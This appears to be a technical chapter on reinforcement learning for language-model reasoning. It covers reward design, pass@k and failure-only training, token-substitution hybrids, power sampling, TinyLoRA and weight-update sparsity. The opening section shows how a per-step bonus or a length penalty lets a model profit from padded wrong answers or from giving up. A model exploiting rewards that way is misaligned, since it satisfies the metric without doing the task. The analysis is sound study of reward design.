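A bonus of 0.1 for every step, never taken back, is a simple example of an unsafe reward. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong solution padded to 14 steps earns 1.4, more than the 1.3 for a correct three-step solution.

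Length penalties have the opposite problem. Suppose a model can solve a problem by a careful method that takes 1,000 tokens and works 95% of the time, or by a quick one that takes 100 tokens and works 80% of the time. With no penalty, the careful method is better. If a right answer earns 1 and each token subtracts 0.0002 from the reward, the careful method earns 0.75 on average and the quick one 0.78, so training should favor the less reliable method. On a problem that requires 10,000 tokens, the penalty is 2, which is more than a right answer can earn, so the best policy is to give up at once.

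Penalizing length only in correct solutions removes the incentive to give up but still favors quick methods. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) tested rewards of this kind on logical proofs. A program checked every step needed for the proof, so a flawed proof earned nothing. One reward gave every correct proof a point. Another gave less for proofs with more steps, with a proof twice as long as the shortest one earning roughly half as much. Two more used A\*, the search algorithm in Kambhampati's maze experiments, to score how directly the proof moved toward its goal.

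The base models, Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, solved almost none of the problems, so the researchers first fine-tuned them on written records of A\* searches. GRPO then raised accuracy on the easier set of proofs under all four rewards. On that set, the plain correctness reward produced the most accurate models, while the step-count reward produced the proofs with the fewest steps. On a harder set, the A\* rewards generally gave results between those of the other two, although the 3-billion-parameter model was most accurate before any reinforcement learning. In these experiments, the reward influenced which proofs the models kept producing, once fine-tuning had taught them to produce some correct ones.

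An unsafe reward isn't always harmful. Yu and colleagues also tried adding a point for sufficient reasoning to the usual point for a right answer. Under that rule, a wrong answer with clear reasoning earns as much as a right answer with vague reasoning, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't hold. In practice, causal importance and sufficiency both improved, and accuracy stayed about the same. On tasks the model could hardly ever solve, the extra reward didn't reliably raise accuracy.

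### Training for at least one success in k

Other rewards aim to preserve variety. The most direct option is to train for pass@k instead of accuracy. If the success rate on a problem is J, the objective becomes 1 − (1 − J)^k, and the weight on that problem's gradient is

k(1 − J)^(k−1)

With k = 8, the weight is 5.6 when J is 5% but only 0.06 when J is 50%. Training therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves and gives almost no weight to those it solves half the time.

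Rewarding pass@k protects variety only indirectly. Since pass@k always increases with J, training on one problem follows the same path as before, and the more common correct path A still gains probability relative to B. But training slows greatly once the model succeeds fairly often, which leaves B with more probability than if training had continued.

The change of weights can also lower ordinary accuracy. For example, if an update changes the success rates on two problems from 90% and 10% to 70% and 15%, average accuracy falls from 50% to 42.5%, but average pass@8 rises from 78% to 86%. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (Liu, Qian and Chen, 2026) reports that Barakat and colleagues found this kind of trade-off, in which training for pass@k made pass@1 worse because the gradients of different problems conflicted.

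### Training on failures only

Another idea is to penalize wrong attempts with a reward of −1 and give correct ones 0. These are the usual rewards of 0 and 1 with 1 subtracted from each, so the average update is the same.

Individual updates differ, though. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 20%, with a single failing path taking the remaining 60%, and the model makes one large update with a step size of 1:

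| | Path A | Path B | Failing path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| After rewarding one sample of A | 47% | 17% | 35% |
| After penalizing one sample of the failing path | 27% | 27% | 45% |

When a problem has two correct paths, A and B, rewarding A takes probability from B, while penalizing a failure raises the probability of both equally. Training on failures therefore avoids the narrowing that occurs when one correct path happens to be sampled more often, and the training stops when no failures are left. It doesn't remove the steady drift toward whichever correct path was more common at the start, because that drift is part of the average update.

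Zhu and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025). Training on failures alone raised pass@k above the base model's at every k up to 256, and often matched or beat GRPO. Training on successes alone raised accuracy but lowered pass@k at large k, as we would expect from the calculation. Both models are from the Qwen family, which is a reason for some caution given the results with random rewards.

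### Turning occasional successes into first answers

A developer can also leave the reward alone and change which successes the model learns from. Liu, Qian and Chen did this with supervised fine-tuning. For each practice problem, they took the model's most likely answer and eight random samples. They kept only the problems where the most likely answer was wrong and at least one sample was right, and trained on one correct response for each.

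They compared this with training on the same number of correct responses chosen without regard to the first answer, using two multiple-choice tests of logical reasoning. On LogiQA 2.0, their method raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 50.3% to 62.6%, while the comparison method raised it to 60.3%. Across three models and both tests, their method led by an average of 1.6 points, but only one of the six differences was statistically significant. Training on every correct response worked better than either method, reaching 65.9% for Llama on LogiQA, but it used three times as many problems.

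Most of the benefit came from failures that the first few samples had corrected. Problems that needed a deeper search added nothing overall, and replacing them with the answers to problems the model never solved lowered accuracy. Lucky guesses may partly explain this. Eight uniform guesses among four options would include the right one 90% of the time, and a response that reached it by bad reasoning would pass the check and enter the training set.

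The method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by only 0.3 points on each test. Extra samples corrected only about 2% of the model's test problems, so training had very little to turn into better first answers.

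## Borrowing a few word choices from the trained model

A model's score after training doesn't show which of the changes improved it. One way to find out is to let the base model write a solution but replace some of its tokens with ones the trained model prefers. If a few replacements raise the base model's accuracy to the trained model's level, most of the benefit of training must depend on those choices.

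Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained from it with GRPO, without supervised fine-tuning first. (The first author is Siyu Zhang, not the Charlie Zhang of the pretraining experiments.) They gave both models 16 attempts at each of the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt.

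### Replacing 4% of the tokens

Both models read the problem and the text so far, and each token is then chosen as follows:

1. Each model computes its probabilities for the next token.
2. If the two models have different first choices, the program writes the trained model's first choice.
3. If they have the same first choice, the base model samples a token in the usual way.
4. Both models read the extended text, and the process repeats.

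The program used the trained model's token at about 4% of positions. This raised accuracy from 10.00% to 18.44%. The trained model scored 19.32%, so the substitutions recovered 90.5% of the gain from training (95% interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, they recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including a Llama pair.

One AIME problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives one family of 67 pairs and another of 51. The pair (0, 0) belongs to both, so the answer is 117. The base model failed all 16 attempts, answering 118 in two of them. When one hybrid attempt reached 51 + 67 = 118, the base model's first choice was to begin a new section, while the trained model's was "Wait". After that word, the hybrid wrote that it should check for overlap, and the base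 model supplied most of the check and reached 117.

The headline result is less surprising than it sounds, because the two models have the same first choice at the other 96% of positions. There, the base model usually writes what the trained model would have written, so the hybrid stays close to the trained model by design. The experiment mainly shows that two models can have very different scores and still rarely differ in their first choice for the next token.

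### "Alright" and "Wait"

All 1,920 hybrid attempts began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. To see how much this word contributed, Zhang and colleagues made the base model begin with it and then continue on its own. They also tested fixed rules for adding "Wait", which the trained model wrote 5.7 times per attempt and the base model 0.3 times.

| Condition | Accuracy | Solved within 16 attempts |
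|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 30.00% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35.00% |
| The same, with the base model's own first choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.74% | 36.67% |
| Hybrid | 18.44% | 43.33% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 40.00% |
| Base model, with "Wait" added by rule | 4.48% | 20.83% |

The opening word alone recovered 35% of the gain. Part of this may come from correcting a problem caused by the prompt. In 43% of hybrid attempts, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", which suggests that the base model was continuing the chat format instead of answering.

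After the same opening, the later replacements added another 5.2 points. Using the base model's own first choice at uncertain points gave less than a third of that extra gain (third row of the table), so it matters which token the trained model prefers, not just that the hybrid samples less randomly at those points.

The rule for "Wait" replaced a section heading with the word whenever the heading came right after a formula. This cut accuracy by more than half. Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, and all 282 attempts with six or more insertions failed. The trained model used the word about as often and benefited from it, so frequency can't explain why "Wait" helps.

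Most replacements were also much less conspicuous than "Wait". In 38 successful hybrid attempts at problems the base model had failed 16 times, three quarters of the replacements that changed the text were ordinary changes of wording. Only 2.6% were openings, pauses or the start of words such as "Re-examine". Some replacements corrected a number that contradicted an earlier part of the solution.

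### Power sampling

Perhaps the base model needs no outside help, only a better way of sampling from its own probabilities. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed a method called power sampling, which raises the probability of every whole solution path to a power α and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability ∝ old probability^α

With α above 1, power sampling shifts probability from unlikely paths to likely ones. Lowering the temperature sharpens one token at a time, whereas power sampling takes account of where each token leads. Suppose opening *a* leads to a single path with probability 40%, and opening *b* leads to three paths with 20% each. With α = 2, *a* gets a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and *b* gets 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so power sampling picks *a* 57% of the time. Sharpening only the first token uses *b*'s total probability of 60%, so it compares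 0.4² with 0.6² and picks *a* 31% of the time.

Nobody can list every path, so Karan and Du use a standard technique for sampling from probabilities that are known only up to a constant factor. The program repeatedly picks a random point in the text, has the model rewrite everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version. If the base model itself proposes the rewrite, the formula for keeping it simplifies to

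probability of keeping the new text = min(1, (p(new) / p(old))^(α − 1))

With α = 4, the program always keeps a new version that is more likely than the old one, and has a one-in-eight chance of keeping one that is half as likely.

Power sampling uses no verifier, so it can help only if likely paths tend to be correct. In the 17 × 24 example from the first section, the five paths had probabilities of 1/8, 1/8, 3/8, 2/8 and 1/8, and only the first two were correct. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power gives weights in the ratio 1 : 1 : 81 : 16 : 1. The success rate falls from 25% to 2% because the most likely path contains a mistake, whereas a reward for correct answers would raise it.

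Karan and Du nevertheless report that power sampling nearly matched GRPO on MATH-500 and outperformed it on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, without GRPO's loss of variety over repeated attempts. If this held generally, sharpening alone could produce most of the accuracy gained from training.

Zhang and colleagues found much smaller gains with the same α of 4. On MATH-500, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5%, while GRPO reached 84.4%. Across their three pairs of models, it recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain. On AIME, it brought no consistent gain:

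| Base model and test | Ordinary sampling | Always the first choice | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.6% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 20.8% | 23.3% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

On AIME, power sampling also raised the share of attempts with no final answer from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition from 7% to 13%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favors likely text may well favor repetition. The attempts also had a length limit, and more refinement steps might have helped.

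The two teams used different base models and compared them with different GRPO-trained versions, so their results don't directly contradict each other. One of Karan and Du's three models was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which also improved when trained with random rewards and could complete many MATH-500 questions from memory. Favoring likely text may help that model more than most. On harder problems, where the most likely solution is usually wrong, knowing which attempts succeeded seems to matter much more.

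### Coverage at 256 attempts

The hybrid also solved more problems than the trained model when both had many attempts. For the 4-billion-parameter models, Zhang and colleagues estimated coverage of the 120 AIME problems as follows:

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.26% | 19.77% | 18.98% |
| 16 | 31.02% | 39.41% | 41.69% |
| 128 | 52.50% | 57.10% | 60.96% |
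| 256 | 61.64% | 61.40% | 67.50% |

At 256 attempts, the base model caught up with the trained one, as in the comparisons by Yue and colleagues, but the hybrid still scored higher than both. It led the trained model by 6.1 points (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0) and the base model by 5.9 points (−0.3 to 10.7). The second interval includes zero, so the lead over the base model could be due to chance.

Mixing whole attempts from the two models didn't have the same effect. The researchers used the trained model for 92% of attempts and the base model for the rest. This matched the hybrid's accuracy on a single attempt but solved only 61.45% of the problems after 256 attempts. The hybrid's advantage must therefore come from combining the models within an attempt.

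The comparison gives each method the same number of attempts, but the hybrid uses more computation because it runs two models for every token and its attempts are nearly twice as long as the base model's. The base model gained 9 points when its attempts doubled from 128 to 256, which is more than the hybrid's lead. With equal computation, the base model might have scored higher than the hybrid.

These results also don't show what either model can do alone. The base model had help in choosing about 250 tokens per attempt, so a hybrid success doesn't mean that the base model would find the solution within a feasible number of attempts. The trained model chose those tokens to continue text written partly by the base model, which it might never have written itself. The hybrid is a third policy with its own probabilities. Its coverage shows that the trained model's choices can be useful without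 all of that model's loss of variety, but it doesn't settle whether training created new solution paths. Zhang and colleagues express the same reservation.

### Where the two models differ

Other researchers have found similarly small differences with other models. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, studied two models trained from Qwen2.5-32B, one from the SimpleRL-Zoo project and the other trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher clipping limit and no KL penalty. They swapped tokens where the two models' probabilities differed by more than a set amount, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They also ran the experiment in reverse, putting the base model's tokens into the trained model's text. These are the results on AIME 2024:

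| Trained model | Whose tokens were inserted | Tokens changed per attempt | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Trained model's | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model's | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO | Trained model's | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model's | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Replacing about 30 of the SimpleRL model's tokens with the base model's choices was enough to erase all the accuracy gained from training. Many of the replacements would have looked just as sensible to a human reader as the originals. Accuracy changed gradually as Meng and colleagues allowed more swaps, so the gain didn't depend on a single word. The stronger model needed more swaps, which suggests that better training changes more choices.

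In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared four pairs of base and trained models on MATH-500. At 1% to 4% of positions, the trained model's first choice differed from the base model's but was still among the base model's five most likely tokens, ranking about second on average. The base model's entropy was roughly 8 to 13 times as high at these positions as at those where the models agreed, so training had mainly changed choices the base model was already uncertain about.

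The paper's text reports no case in which the trained model's first choice fell outside the base model's top five, but its table gives rates between 0.01% and 0.12% of positions. At 0.12%, a 1,000-token attempt would contain about one such choice. For the DAPO model, Meng and colleagues found that about 5% of the first choices at strongly changed positions had a probability below 1% in the base model. Such choices were more common in the stronger of their two models, and they warn that these rare cases may still be important.

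Akgül and colleagues also replaced the base model's token wherever the trained model's was different, and report that this reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. It had to, because both models always output their most likely token, so replacing every token that differed would produce the trained model's own text.

A more informative test used the trained model's token wherever the base model's entropy was above a threshold, whether or not the two models disagreed. This matched the trained model's performance for one pair of models, came close for another and clearly improved on the base model for the other two. Random replacements at the points of disagreement did no better than the base model. So the base model's uncertainty can show roughly where a change is needed, but not which token to write.

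### ReasonMaxxer

If training changes so few choices, a simpler method might be enough to make the same changes. Akgül and colleagues built one, called ReasonMaxxer, that has no reinforcement-learning loop:

1. The base model makes 20 attempts at each of 150 mathematics problems, and a program checks the answers.
2. The researchers keep 50 problems with both successes and failures, which gives them 1,000 attempts.
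3. Each attempt gets an advantage by the same formula as in GRPO.
4. At high-entropy positions, training raises the probability of tokens from successful attempts and lowers that of tokens from failed ones.
5. Everywhere else, a penalty keeps the model close to its original probabilities.

ReasonMaxxer keeps the base model frozen and trains only a small add-on. It raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 29.8% to 50.2%, compared with 49.6% for the SimpleRL-Zoo version. Training cost about $4, compared with an estimated $200 for SimpleRL-Zoo. The researchers say that ReasonMaxxer matches or exceeds full reinforcement learning on models from several families, at roughly a thousandth of the cost.

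Some of the scores for the comparison models look too low. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which its developers trained from Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning, scored 64.6% on MATH-500 in these tests, about the same as ReasonMaxxer's 63.6%. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, by Constantin Venhoff and colleagues, reports 95.8% on the same problems for a model of the same name. The two papers' scores for the base model are much closer, at 54.8% and 61.1%. Akgül's team gave all the Qwen models the same plain prompt that was used in training ReasonMaxxer. A model trained with a different prompt may have lost points because of the mismatch, or because the scoring program misread its answers. This makes the claim of equal performance doubtful, at least for this model.

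ReasonMaxxer also keeps most of what is important in the search account. It samples attempts, checks them with a verifier and makes the choices that led to success more likely. It doesn't repeat the process by having the improved model make new attempts and learn from them. Its results suggest that one round of trial and error can produce a large gain when the base model already solves some of the problems, but they don't show that a model can improve without trial and error.

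Training on failed attempts helped here as well. When trained only on successful attempts, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 39.8% on MATH-500, about halfway between the base model and the full method.

### Learning when to reason

Token replacement lets the trained model write part of the solution. Venhoff and colleagues borrowed less specific guidance about which kind of reasoning should come next. They used a small network to sort the trained model's internal activity into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They then trained a steering vector for each category. Adding this set of numbers to the base model's internal activity pushes the model toward that kind of reasoning.

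In their hybrid, the base model writes all the text. Where the two models prefer different tokens, the trained model's activity selects a category, and the program adds the matching vector to the base model.

For four models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered an average of about 76% of the gain on three mathematics tests, with steering at roughly 5% to 12% of positions. On the two harder tests, it recovered only 49% to 60% of the gain for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. For four models distilled from R1, it recovered an average of 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, while distillation teaches new ones.

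Choosing the right kind of reasoning mattered. With a random category, the hybrid recovered only 20% to 28% of the gain in the two pairs tested, compared with about 77% for the full method. Replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model worse. A few vectors can't contain the answers to hundreds of problems, so the base model must have done much of the reasoning.

Still, the researchers trained the vectors to make the base model predict the trained model's next tokens, so the vectors may contain some of what reinforcement learning added. The hybrid also uses the trained model at every step. The low figure for distilled models could mean that distillation taught them new skills or, as the researchers acknowledge, that the method failed to find suitable vectors.

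"When" is also a broad word here, because judging when to check work, try another case or abandon an approach is a large part of the skill of solving problems. For example, someone may know every rule of algebra and still not know which one to use next.

### Does a small change mean that nothing was learned?

Akgül and colleagues infer from the small number of changed tokens that reinforcement learning selects among existing abilities rather than creating new ones. But the number of changed tokens doesn't measure how much the solutions changed, because every borrowed token becomes part of the text that the model continues from. In Zhang's experiment, replacing 4% of tokens almost doubled the average length of an attempt, from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens.

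Gains on single decisions also multiply, as in Wang and colleagues' chains of operations. If a 6,000-token solution depends on 12 independent decisions, raising the success rate on each from 40% to 90% increases the chance of getting all 12 right from about 1 in 60,000 to 28%. Only 0.2% of the tokens need to change, and each correct choice may already have been the base model's second most likely one.

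For the same reason, the fact that nearly all the new choices come from the base model's top five means little. An attempt with 250 uncertain positions and five options at each can go about 10^175 ways. A new argument also doesn't need unusual words, because each word can be a plausible continuation of the ones before it even if the base model would hardly ever produce the whole argument. A strong chess player who overrules a beginner on a few moves per game might choose only moves the beginner had considered, but choosing them would still take skill.

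The trained model's choices are also hard to imitate. Uncertainty in the base model's predictions is a good guide to where the trained model will differ most, but none of the fixed rules Zhang and colleagues tried could replace the trained model's choice of tokens there. The hybrid attempts contained 83,710 different pairs of original and replacement tokens, and the 100 most common pairs made up only 17% of all replacements. Training evidently changed many choices that depend on context, rather than just teaching the model a few useful phrases.

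The experiments limit what the new skill could be. Once a borrowed word had pointed it in a useful direction, the base model could often continue on its own, as it did with the overlapping pairs, so it already had most of the knowledge and many of the individual steps. But questioning a step in the right place doesn't help if neither model can act on the doubt. On a 2024 AIME problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the hybrid assumed in one attempt that the diagonals ran along the coordinate axes. The trained model then supplied "Wait", and the hybrid correctly questioned the assumption but kept it anyway and gave a wrong answer. The base model, the trained model and the hybrid each failed that problem in all 16 attempts.

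## Training a model to reason by changing 13 numbers

Researchers can also measure how much training changed a model by counting parameters instead of tokens. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts all of a model's billions of parameters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze them all and trained an add-on with 13 adjustable numbers, which take up 26 bytes. They report that training the add-on with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, from 76% to 91%.

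### From LoRA to TinyLoRA

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by large matrices of weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves such a matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, which it trains:

W′ = W + AB

A 4,000 × 4,000 matrix has 16 million entries. At rank 1, the smallest setting, A is a single column and B a single row, so LoRA trains only 8,000 numbers for that matrix. The add-on measures how strongly the input points in the direction B, then adds A, scaled by that amount, to the output. A large model has hundreds of these matrices, so even rank-1 LoRA trains about 3 million numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

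An earlier method called LoRA-XS takes the directions from W itself. It uses the singular value decomposition, which describes a matrix by its input directions V, its output directions U and their strengths Σ. LoRA-XS keeps the r strongest directions and trains only an r × r matrix R that recombines them:

W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

TinyLoRA, the method Morris and colleagues introduced, builds R out of fixed random matrices P and trains only the amount v of each:

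R = v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u

Several weight matrices can also share the same v. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven matrices each, so one number per matrix gives 196 parameters. With 13 parameters, about 15 matrices share each number.

The 13 parameters are therefore separate from the model's own weights. A small change to one of them alters millions of weights at once, in a pattern that the pretrained weights and the random matrices have already fixed.

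### How far 13 numbers go

On GSM8K, supervised fine-tuning with the same add-on reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning with GRPO reached 91% and 95%. GRPO added about 4 points even when it trained a single parameter. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million parameters.

But the starting figure of 76% is doubtful. In another table, Morris and colleagues give 88.2% for the same untrained model on the same test, a figure they took from the SimpleRL-Zoo project. They don't explain the difference, which may come from the prompt or from how a program extracted the answers. If 88.2% is the fairer baseline, the 13 numbers added about 3 points, and supervised fine-tuning of the same size made the model worse.

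The researchers also trained on 8,523 harder mathematics problems and tested the models on six benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME 2024. The last four columns below show how much of the gain from full training each size of add-on recovered, calculated from the average scores:

| Starting model | Untrained | Fully trained | 13 or 16 numbers | 196 or 252 | 392 or 504 | Over 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
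| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 55.2 | 66% | 87% | 95% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 48.0 | 29% | 80% | 88% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 59.5 | not tested | 29% | 70% | 80% |

The untrained and fully trained scores again come from SimpleRL-Zoo, so the percentages are approximate, but the result is still weaker with a different starting model. Training 196 numbers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B recovered less than a third of the gain from full training, and training 100,352 recovered only four fifths. On AIME 2024 alone, full training raised this model's score from 13.3% to 40.0%, while training 196 numbers raised it to 20.0%.

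Developers had already trained the two Instruct models to follow instructions and set out an answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had not been trained this way, and its scores depend heavily on the prompt, as the tests with DeepSeek's instruction showed. It may have needed a larger update partly because it had more to learn about answering in the expected way. The best-known result therefore comes from a model that had already had a lot of training after pretraining.

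### Bits per attempt

Morris and colleagues explain the advantage of reinforcement learning by how much information each method asks a model to absorb. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the attempts itself, so without the verdicts they contain nothing it could learn about which answers are right. As in the estimate for R1-Zero, each right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit. If it comes out "correct" with probability p, the exact number of bits is

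H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The GSM8K run used 7,500 problems, with 4 attempts at each and 3 passes through the set. This produced 90,000 verdicts of at most one bit each, so they carried at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. If the success rate rose from 76% to 91%, H fell from 0.80 to 0.44 bits per verdict, and the total was between 39,000 and 72,000 bits.

A written demonstration carries −log₂ π(y | x) bits, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model would have written solution y to problem x on its own. If a solution is 150 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 70%, each token carries 0.51 bits. The whole solution carries 77 bits, compared with at most 12 bits from all the verdicts on one problem. Over 7,500 problems, the demonstrations would carry about 72 kilobytes.

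Most of those 77 bits concern wording, such as whether a sentence begins with "So" or "Then". Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict all of them, and a tiny add-on has no spare capacity for wording. In reinforcement learning, a choice of wording that doesn't affect the answer appears in both successes and failures, so the updates for and against it tend to cancel over many samples.

Morris and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. Thirteen 16-bit numbers can hold 208 bits, less than 1% of the information the verdicts may have carried. The calculation is consistent with a small update but doesn't explain why one this small should be enough.

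Their comparison also changes both the training method and the source of the training text. Reinforcement learning used the model's own text, while supervised fine-tuning used solutions from the dataset. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct attempts would have separated the effect of the reward from the effect of unfamiliar text, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that this might have changed the results.

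Supervised fine-tuning can also work with a fairly small add-on. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 of R1's written solutions, using a rank-1 LoRA with less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model. The LoRA recovered 73% of the gain from full fine-tuning on AIME 2024, 86% on MATH-500 and 90% on graduate-level science questions. It still has millions of parameters, so this result doesn't contradict the GSM8K results, but it shows that even a reasoning model trained by imitation can differ from its starting model by a small, simple update.

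### Do most weights stay the same?

TinyLoRA forces the update to be small, but reinforcement learning can leave most weights unchanged even when it is free to change all of them. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had stayed the same. For R1-Zero the figure was 86%, even after thousands of updates. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

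The changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices. The researchers noted which weights had changed in one run, then trained a new model by changing only those. It scored 72.2% on MATH-500, slightly better than the original model's 69.8%.

Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits. A weight has to change by roughly 1/256 of its size before its stored value changes. A weight of 0.02 has to change by about 0.00008, but at a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one update moves it by about 0.000003. It would take about 26 updates in the same direction to change the stored value.

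In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient in each update, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. Training programs usually keep a second, 32-bit copy of the weights, where the small changes accumulate. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that only 0.54% of the 32-bit weights in a 30-billion-parameter model were unchanged after an update. Miahi and Belilovsky add that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found no sparsity in the weight updates when they trained entirely in 32-bit numbers.

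Rounding may also help explain why separate training runs change many of the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the weights changed in two runs with different random seeds overlapped by about 60%, compared with 37% expected by chance. Smaller weights need smaller changes to cross the rounding threshold, so they are more likely to change in every run.

Even after accounting for rounding, reinforcement learning changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) repeated the count with a method designed for bfloat16 and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Part of the difference probably comes from learning rates, which are usually lower in reinforcement learning because higher ones make training unstable.

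The source of the training text also seems to matter. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct attempts, 91% of its weights stayed the same. But a preference-training method they count as reinforcement learning changed over 90% of the weights when the text was unlike what the model would write. Learning from familiar text may need only small adjustments, whatever the training method.

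Even so, a sparse update can be very large. If 14% of R1-Zero's weights changed, about 94 billion numbers changed. In the four models that Mukherjee and colleagues checked, the updates also had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, so a few directions could not reproduce them exactly. TinyLoRA instead changes nearly every weight in the matrices it adapts, but along only two directions in each. Both kinds of update can raise accuracy, so neither the number of changed weights nor the update's rank measures how much a model has learned.

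### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Training a model on one task can damage its performance on others, which researchers call forgetting. Morris and colleagues cite *RL's Razor*, which found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning changes fewer weights. That explanation is doubtful because rounding hides small changes to nearly all the weights, which are still present in the 32-bit copy.

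A better explanation may be how far the model's behavior has to move. If the starting model solves a problem 76% of the time, the closest policy that always solves it is the starting model with its failures removed, which is also the limit of training with a small KL penalty. The KL divergence of this policy from the starting model is log₂(1/0.76), or 0.4 bits. A model that always wrote the 150-token demonstration from the earlier example would be 77 bits away.

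Both cases are extremes. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model to a few favored paths, which moves it more than 0.4 bits, and supervised fine-tuning rarely makes a model reproduce one text every time. But reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model already writes, so it starts with solutions that need little change, whereas supervised fine-tuning pulls the model toward whatever text the developer supplies. Because all tasks share the same weights, a larger change in behavior on one task seems more likely to disturb the others.

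### A guarantee based on the size of the update

A small update also makes it possible to prove something about new problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used TinyLoRA to calculate a minimum accuracy that a trained model should reach on problems it has not seen. (This is a different Zhu from the one who trained models on failures only.)

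If C bits are enough to describe an update, training can have chosen among at most about 2^C different models. With enough training problems, it is unlikely that any of those models scores much better on them than it would on new problems from the same source. For m training problems and n attempts at each, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true accuracy ≥ training accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

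For mathematics, C was 7,726 bits, m was 456,285 and n was 64. With δ at 5%, the formula subtracts about 8.6 percentage points. The researchers subtract another 2.2 points because they measured accuracy on a sample of 4,096 training problems. Their ordinary LoRA updates were, on average, 14,796 times as large. If the update had taken that many times as many bits, the formula would subtract over 1,000 points and provide no guarantee.

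They applied the method to Qwen3.5-4B in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the starting model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the trained model's. The largest gain was on database queries, where the starting model solved about one task in twenty. These tasks require a strict answer format, so some of that gain may come from learning the format.

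The gains can't come from a list of memorized answers stored in the update, because its 7,726 bits amount to about one bit for every 59 training problems. The starting model could still have memorized some answers. The guarantee assumes that the training problems are fresh draws that played no part in choosing the starting model, but the mathematics problems come from a public collection that may have been in its pretraining text. If they were, the guarantee doesn't strictly hold.

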